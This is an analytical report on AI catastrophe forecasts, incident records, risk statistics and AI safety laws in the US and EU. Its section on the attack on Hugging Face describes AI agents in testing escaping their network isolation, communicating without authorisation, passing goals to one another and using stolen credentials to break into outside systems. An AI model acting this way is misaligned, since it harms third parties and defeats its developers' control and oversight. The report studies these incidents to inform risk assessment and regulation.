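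Superforecasters were more worried than experts about much smaller disasters. In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently expect serious accidents but doubt that they will grow into a global catastrophe.

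Questions that accept either deaths or financial damage also imply an exchange rate between the two:

| Question | Deaths | Or damage | Damage treated as equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| AIRO, one threshold for smaller harms | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophe | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

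If a life is valued at $10 million, the figure US agencies use, LEAP's definition is easier to meet through deaths than through financial losses, while the reverse is true of the MIT panel's definition, by a wide margin. Someone who hears "21.5%" and imagines a million deaths is probably imagining a much worse event than many of the experts did. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

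The definition of an AI-caused disaster can also be unclear. In the rapid world, the median LEAP expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Experts who gave a higher share argued that AI was becoming involved in every route to disaster, so a pandemic or a war without it was hard to imagine. A forecaster who counts every war in which armies use AI will give a higher number than one who counts only wars that AI starts, even if both expect the same future.

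The MIT panel's figures are averages, while the other exercises report medians. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 5%. This difference can make it hard to tell whether opinion has changed. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average Metaculus estimate of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Hadshar listed an earlier Metaculus figure of 1.9% for extinction from AI. The site's users may have become more worried, or the two figures may summarise similar opinions in different ways.

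The format of the answer can matter even more, at least for the public. Their median estimate of extinction risk fell more than 100,000-fold when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, since the superforecasters gave an estimate as small as 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 when answering in percentages.

A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* questioned how the institute reported the panel's forecasts of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each description in December 2030, but reported their answers as probabilities. A panellist who expected 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they were sure that most would choose something else. The commenter was not sure this was a mistake, but it would matter to anyone using the answers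 as the odds of rapid progress.

Strict definitions can also exclude events very similar to the one being forecast. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

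Even a clear quotation can change meaning when others repeat it. The AIRO announcement cited the LEAP experts' 2% alongside a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributed to Dario Amodei. It linked to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), where Amodei's answer is much vaguer. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

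Amodei did not mention extinction or give a date when he gave his 25% figure. Readers understandably took it to mean extinction, because Axios describes p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. His two percentages add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed or disappointing future, so he seems to have been dividing the future loosely into good and bad. The "catastrophic outcome" that Scribner attributes to him is closer to what he said, and his estimate is not directly comparable with a forecast that 10% of humanity will die.

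### The record on AI progress

Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2050. By 2025, however, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. AI did better than most participants expected on three standard tests and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July 2025. The two groups had given these results the following probabilities:

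| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But a single mistake about the speed of AI progress would explain all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

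Participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they did not simply underestimate technology in general. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they were no more accurate than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

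Participants' scores on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the organisers could not use the scores, as they had hoped, to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. More questions will resolve in 2030, but few of them resemble a catastrophe, so they will not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that anyone can measure skill at forecasting such rare events.

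Forecasts since the tournament have also mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the predictions of several groups with 18 months of results:

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.
- Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models did so in April.
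- Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% in September 2026.

The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. A year later, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one by 2040. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

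Todd describes making similar errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also gave too little weight to small gains on hard tests. If ability grows by a steady multiple, a score may rise from 10% to 20% as quickly as it rose from 2% to 4%.

Todd was not a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the tournament's organisers, who wrote their questions years in advance, found the same error. Williams and colleagues also found it in their biological-risk study, in which they asked when AI would match top virologists.

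Forecasts erred in both directions. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Some recent forecasts still look slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The superforecasters, who had forecast slower progress than the experts in 2022, expected this by 2028, and the public by 2037. Todd had predicted six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. If task length doubles from three hours to six between April and December 2026 and keeps growing at that rate, it will reach eight hours in about April 2027.

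### The record of AI forecasters

The institute trusts AIRO mostly because of ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems predict future events. Half the questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

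Statistically indistinguishable results don't show that performance is equal. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so chance could easily explain the difference. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, so chance could explain those differences too, but the systems could also be somewhat worse. Even so, parity probably came earlier than predicted. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 extrapolation that put it around late 2026.

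Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows teams do better. The company also complained that some market questions only required looking up sports or climate records. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown, and nobody had checked whether the new leading models' forecasts also followed market prices that closely.

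The company has a stake in the answer, but the institute itself lists the old human baseline as a weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from Metaculus, reports that a team of the site's best forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. As of May 2026, Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems. AI has improved considerably since those contests, and Alexander now considers it at least as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

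That record supports AIRO's forecasts for 2050 only indirectly. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so the test mostly measures accuracy over weeks or months. AIRO also uses general-purpose models, which Alexander thinks are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. Sarma and colleagues think it is still unclear whether AI will be as accurate on vaguer questions about the distant future. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem suggests that AI systems, like people, tend to underestimate AI.

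### From faster progress to higher risk

Forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress, so a government that plans to write safety rules when AI reaches some level of ability should expect that level to arrive earlier than the median forecast. This record also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to wait, to the extent that the advice depends on slow growth in what AI can do. Their expectation that society would take a long time to feel the effects has held up better, since there has been no large change in GDP or employment.

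Its bearing on catastrophe is less direct. People who expected rapid progress have the better record so far, and many of them also expect disaster, but being right about the first does not show that they are right about the second. If progress is either rapid or slow, the probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

Success at predicting AI progress is evidence about how likely rapid progress is. The LEAP experts' median forecasts of AI catastrophe for 2050 were 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 25% chance would get a total of 2%, which is also the panel's overall forecast. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 75% brings the total to 4%, and certainty of rapid progress brings it to 5%.

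Evidence about speed alone therefore cannot raise this person's estimate above 5%. To reach Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, they would also have to believe that rapid progress is much more dangerous than the median expert thinks, for example because alignment attempts will fail and people will be unable to regain control.

The tournament provides some evidence that different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement. When participants in a later survey assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

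Even those increases may be partly due to the question's wording. The later question asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause, and the superforecasters had already estimated a 1% chance of extinction from all causes. If they read the question literally, the assumption of AGI may hardly have changed their estimate.

Faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but it does not necessarily increase the danger in every way. Tournament participants also argued that AI could improve computer security and help researchers make AI safer. To weigh these effects, a government would need to know how often capable systems act against their instructions and how well people can stop them, and mathematics scores don't measure either.

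## What recorded harms reveal about harms that have not yet happened

Incident records show more directly than mathematics scores how often AI systems hurt people or act against their instructions. But almost every recorded harm is far smaller than a global catastrophe. People who want to judge AI product by product treat these records as the best available evidence, while people who fear extinction reply that there are no records yet for the systems that might cause it. How much we can learn about large harms from small ones depends on how complete the records are and whether both kinds of harm have the same causes.

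### What the records count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026) sorts them by type in *AI Incident Roundup*. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political manipulation for 25, and errors in court filings and other formal documents for 19. Only 11 involve AI agents or cybersecurity. Fifteen incidents concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton had gone back through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

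The entries also differ greatly in severity. A system that skipped and misread graduates' names at an Arizona college counts as one incident, as does a targeting system reportedly implicated in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school.

Reports to the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. That growth could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists looking for such stories. Nobody counts how often AI is used, so the reports can't show whether harm per use rose or fell. If use doubled each year while incidents rose by 50%, for example, harm per use would have fallen by a quarter each year.

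The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,935 entries by November 10, 2026, because software compiles it from the news. It mixes harms with warnings. Entries for that day include a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The software also makes mistakes. The summary of one entry, about a police warning in Hyderabad, mentions significant financial fraud, but the reason given for the entry's classification is that no actual harm occurred.

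A list that covers one kind of harm can be more useful than a broader one. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 reported AI-assisted cyberattacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026, 177 of them from 2026. AI carried out some or all of the attack itself in 79 of those 177 (45%), compared with 13 of 80 (16%) in 2025. The rising share is better evidence of a real change than the rising total, since wider press coverage alone would raise the total. But reporters may prefer stories about autonomous attacks, which would inflate the share, and two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases.

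Court cases can bring out internal documents and sworn testimony, which newspapers rarely get. But a harm reaches court only if someone notices it, traces it to a defendant and is able to sue. As Tech Policy Press explains in an argument for stricter liability, most American injury claims also require proof of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable precautions, so harm that a careful company causes may never appear in a judgment. Judges check citations and publish their sanctions, so the database has many entries about lawyers who filed invented citations. A job applicant whom software scored unfairly may never find out, and the same batch of 148 has only five entries for harms in hiring, pricing and other economic matters.

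Companies see far more of what their systems do than courts or journalists do, but they decide what to look for and what to publish. OpenAI's scan of "tens of millions" of coding-agent records, which Newport cited in defence of ordinary agents, found no high-severity incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a gap in the company's monitoring, which covered most internal use of coding agents but not the hacking tests that led to the summer's worst incident.

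Tests can reveal a model's dangerous tendencies before the public is exposed to them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But testers can only look for failures they have thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, expects some failures to appear only once people use a model in the full range of real situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case six months later, in which staff using a new long-running model saw failures that its tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

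### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose the chance of a serious incident in any one run of an agent is *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without an incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After *n* trials with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

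For ten million runs without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in ten million, so 300 incidents in the next billion runs would still be compatible with the record. Five million users who each started ten runs a day would reach a billion runs in 20 days. If OpenAI's "tens of millions" meant 30 million, the bound would fall to 100 incidents per billion runs.

If OpenAI's monitor catches only half of all serious incidents, the bound for ten million runs doubles to 600 per billion.

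The assumption that the runs are independent is also doubtful. Ten million runs might come from 1,000 companies, with the danger depending mostly on how each company sets up its agents. The effective sample size is then closer to 1,000 than to ten million, and up to 0.3% of the setups could be dangerous even though none has caused a recorded harm.

A clean record is also weak evidence about a different model or a different use. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a technical barrier, while the new long-running model often kept trying to get around it. Millions of clean runs by the earlier models would not have revealed this behavior.

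Anthropic found Claude's first three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 runs of hacking tests, according to SmarterX, a company that produces a podcast on AI. That is about 21 per million runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 63. Ten million coding runs without a serious incident give an upper bound of 0.3 per million, less than a tenth of the low end of that interval. The two companies may define a serious incident differently, but the gap is large enough that a record from coding is a poor guide to the risk in hacking tests. Anthropic's count may also be too low. According to SmarterX, neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations noticed the break-ins at the time, and Anthropic later found a fourth.

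The rule of three also gives the length of clean record needed to rule out a catastrophe. To be confident that the chance of disaster over the next *N* runs is below 1%, a regulator needs 300*N* clean runs, because the chance per run must be below 0.01/*N*. For the coming year, that means 300 equally busy years without a disaster. Aviation authorities have the same problem with their standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No new aircraft can fly that long before it carries passengers, so the authorities rely heavily on analysing and testing its parts and their backups. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence about each safeguard and about what could make several of them fail together.

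### From small losses to large ones

Harms that have already happened might seem to offer a way around this. Insurers often estimate rare large losses from common small ones by assuming a power law, the pattern that researchers found in deaths from terrorism. For a small loss *x*₀ and a larger loss *x*, the pattern is

events above x = events above x₀ × (x₀ / x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose AI causes 100 losses a year above $1 million. This figure and the exponents below are hypothetical, because nobody has a complete list of AI losses.

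| Exponent α | Events a year above $1 billion | Average wait for $1 billion | Average wait for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| 1.25 | 0.018 | 56 years | 18,000 years |
| 1.5 | 0.003 | 316 years | 316,000 years |

All three rows give the same figure for losses above $1 million, but the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 32 at $1 billion and 316 at $100 billion.

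A year of good data would not be enough to tell which row is right. The standard error of an estimated exponent is about α/√*n*, where *n* is the number of losses. An estimate of 1.25 from a year with 100 losses would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 1.5, which covers the table's whole range. Ten such years would narrow the interval to about 1.17 to 1.33, and the estimate for billion-dollar losses would then be uncertain by a factor of three. That is precise enough for many purposes, but AI systems change too fast to treat ten years of losses as one sample.

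Gaps in the record make the estimate worse. Suppose the true exponent is 1.5, and a database includes every loss above $10 million but only a third of those between $1 million and $10 million. An analyst using these records will estimate an exponent of about 1.05 and predict eight times the true number of billion-dollar losses. If companies hid their largest losses instead, the analyst would predict too few.

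More data on small losses would not help predict large ones if the two came from different processes. One victim's loss to a scam is limited by that person's savings, although the scammer can find more victims. A computer worm can keep spreading until somebody stops it, so extrapolating from small outbreaks to larger ones is reasonable over a modest range. Nobody could estimate the chance of human extinction by extrapolating from records of fake investment adverts and sanctioned lawyers.

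Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience, and they compare AI with medicine. A drug regulator already knows what liver damage looks like and mainly has to find out how often a new drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that let regulators count such harm, and advanced AI has nothing comparable yet.

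Small incidents can provide good evidence about one stage of a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a catastrophe into five stages: a failure starts, has serious effects, spreads widely, gets past attempts to stop it, and finally destroys the means of recovery. Evidence for one stage can replace a guess about that stage with an observation, but it doesn't establish the others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

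In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. It gave many of their agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but those agents found ways to get both. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, and the hacking tests resumed after repairs.

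OpenAI's agents began looking for answers elsewhere when they got stuck on the tests. From July 10 they used stolen credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received its own alert on July 19 and connected its agents to the attack the next day.

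The direct loss was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had got into four accounts on other services. The attack didn't improve the agents' test scores. Most of them already had the right answers, but continued the attack because they expected the grader to check how they had found those answers. The grader did not check this.

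The known extent of the problem grew as more people looked. In its July 28 update, OpenAI reported that it had found nothing else as severe. By September 9, Fortune (2026) was reporting that agents had reached 12 more websites, and researchers had found nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The OECD's monitor also lists a June breach of an Australian health department website by an OpenAI agent. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Marcus (2026) notes in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total depends heavily on what the investigators count as an incident, but it shows how little outsiders could have learned from the public record in July.

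Many engineers blame the attack on negligence. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, faults the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and thinks talk of autonomous machines helps it escape responsibility. Lawfare makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's account of the attack. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts attribute the summer's incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Newport compares the tests to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate, hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

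OpenAI's own findings strongly support this reading. The agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The company also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved its monitoring.

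Others see the attack as an early loss of control. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, argues that OpenAI was responsible for its models but did not fully control them. The column replies that OpenAI failed to notice for days while its agents broke into a partner's systems, and that a victim has little reason to care whether the intruder is sentient. It was responding to readers who had dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt, or as nothing to worry about because software has no intentions.

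The best evidence for this second reading is what the agents did without instructions. Unauthorised communication became more common as training went on, and OpenAI thinks it began as a side effect of teaching other agents to work together. Agents passed goals to one another, and one that had hesitated to attack a real company went ahead after another told it to. Some refused to take part, and one described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Isolating the test environment better would contain this behaviour but not remove it.

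The trouble also occurred outside hacking tests. Fortune reports that agents working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa exchanged more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites. This suggests that the problem is not limited to the agents Newport wants to ban, which have hacking tools and few restrictions. However, the harm on those sites was trivial, and the serious break-in did come from the kind of system he describes.

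The two readings are compatible and support many of the same repairs, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen once companies test more carefully. If negligence was the main cause, serious incidents should become rare, whereas if the agents' behaviour is the deeper problem, it should keep reappearing in new forms as models improve. Even if the rate of incidents per run fell 100-fold, 100 times as many runs would produce the same number of incidents.

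On the question of catastrophe, the attack is evidence about the early stages in the Sienickis' sequence. Agents escaped their restrictions, cooperated and damaged a third party. But the attempt to stop them succeeded, the damage was repairable, and the agents were trying to get test answers. How far this should change someone's p(doom) depends on what they expected beforehand. If they think such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, an estimate of 1% should rise to about 2%, and an estimate of 10% to about 18%. Someone who expected careless companies to have an accident like this in either world should not change their estimate.

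### Harms that no single product shows

Some harms are spread too thinly for any victim to report. The AI Incident Database includes an allegation that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. If such software added one cent a gallon to ten billion gallons, drivers would lose $100 million, and hardly any of them would notice. A product-level analysis can still find this kind of harm if someone adds up the small losses.

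Other harms accumulate across many products. The database's recent entries on false legal citations and quotations involve ChatGPT, Claude and Westlaw's CoCounsel, and an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on precedents that did not exist. Each maker could show that its own product causes few such errors. But later judges may cite a ruling based on an invented case, and analyzing each product separately does not measure the reliability of case law as a whole.

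Dependence on a shared AI model is hard to see in records of separate failures. Suppose 100 hospitals each have an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is effectively zero. If they all run on the same model and always fail together, that chance is one in 1,000. Each hospital's record would look the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to ask the hospitals which model they use and whether they can work without it.

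Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower route to catastrophe in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take those decisions back. No single incident would mark the change, and every product might work as promised. People may still be able to overrule or replace the systems, so delegation alone does not mean that they have lost control. An organisation could test this by switching a system off for a day and seeing whether its staff can still do the work.

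Systems that companies use only internally, such as the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, rarely appear in the public record. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, 2% of incidents occurred before a system's release. Journalists have little chance of hearing about incidents involving these systems, though the low share may also mean that unreleased systems do little harm.

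KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that, as of late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed models escaping containment. Other developers may have had no such failures, may not have looked for them, or may have chosen not to report them. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many runs each company checked, how it checked them, and how many failures it found. Three break-ins in 140,000 runs give a rough rate, but no rate can be calculated for the 12 additional websites because the number of runs is missing.

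## What laws, governments and AI companies base their decisions on

Governments are starting to receive some of these missing figures. California requires the largest AI developers to report certain incidents and to send the state regular summaries of the dangers of models they use internally, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Like the other main AI rules in the United States and Europe, these laws base duties on facts that are easier to check than a p(doom), such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, what a customer uses it for, or whether it injured somebody. None of these rules requires anyone to provide a p(doom).

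| Rule | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Computing power used in training, and the developer's revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Similar, plus registration with the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules on uses | A listed use, such as screening job applicants | Risk management, records and human oversight | Bans on some uses in force since February 2025 |
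| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Very high capability, presumed above a level of computing power | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect that causes injury or certain other damage | Pay compensation | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |
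| White House accord | A company's signature | Monitoring team, auditor, controls, board review | Voluntary, with deadlines on December 31 and January 31 |

### Large models and large disasters

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear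 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition combines the two approaches. The dangers it lists closely resemble those feared by people who worry about extinction, and the legislature mentions biological attacks and loss of control in its findings. But its threshold for harm is much closer to the scale of an industrial accident. The forecasting studies' threshold for a global catastrophe is 16 million times as high.

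The definition contains no probability, so one developer could treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an incident as material and another could set the cutoff at 1 in 100,000. Developers also choose their own capability thresholds, but the law requires them to describe how they define and assess those thresholds, what safeguards they apply, and how they use outside assessors.

One exclusion makes marginal risk a legal consideration. A model's output does not count if the same information is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". Under that wording, a developer cannot use the fact that a rival's model already gives the same answer to argue that its own model adds no danger.

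SB 53's single-incident requirement leaves out harm that happens to one person at a time. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in separate conversations, they would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. Other laws and the courts have to deal with that kind of harm.

It is also unclear whether the law would have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophic risk caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke their restrictions during hacking tests, and nobody was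 injured. Lawyers could disagree about whether those tests were designed to elicit what the agents did.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In his veto message, he complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still applies to models based on their size, not their use, although it imposes much lighter requirements on developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not, but it also set a higher threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

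Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach some level of ability, and better methods cut that by two-thirds in a year. The next developer to reach the same level would need about 7 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the law. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models may become dangerous, and it required a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

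### What New York removed

New York's legislature first passed a law that depended much more directly on a judgment of risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. To apply the ban, somebody would have had to decide how likely such harm was and how high a likelihood was unreasonable.

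Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), has no ban on unreasonably risky releases and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

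Other changes made the law milder. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have fitted that description much more easily than the final one. New York still gives developers less time to report an incident than California does, 72 hours compared with 15 days.

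New York's final law lets the state fine large developers that break the frameworks they publish. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties.

New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point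 for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order did not stop California's law from taking effect or New York from opening its register.

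### Uses, models and injuries in European law

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as risk analysis formulas do. Legislators sorted uses into tiers in advance rather than having officials calculate probability and severity case by case. They banned a few uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and classed others as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, grades students or decides who gets credit. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records and make human oversight possible.

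The EU AI Act applies product-level analysis to whole categories at once. This makes the rules predictable, because a company can look up its product on a list, but also crude. The duties are much the same for a hiring tool that ranks 100,000 applicants a year as for one that ranks 50. The Act allows some exceptions, such as for a system that only performs a narrow procedural task. Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

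American states have tried the same approach. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a 2024 Colorado law that required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. By March 2026, Colorado had delayed the law until at least June 2026.

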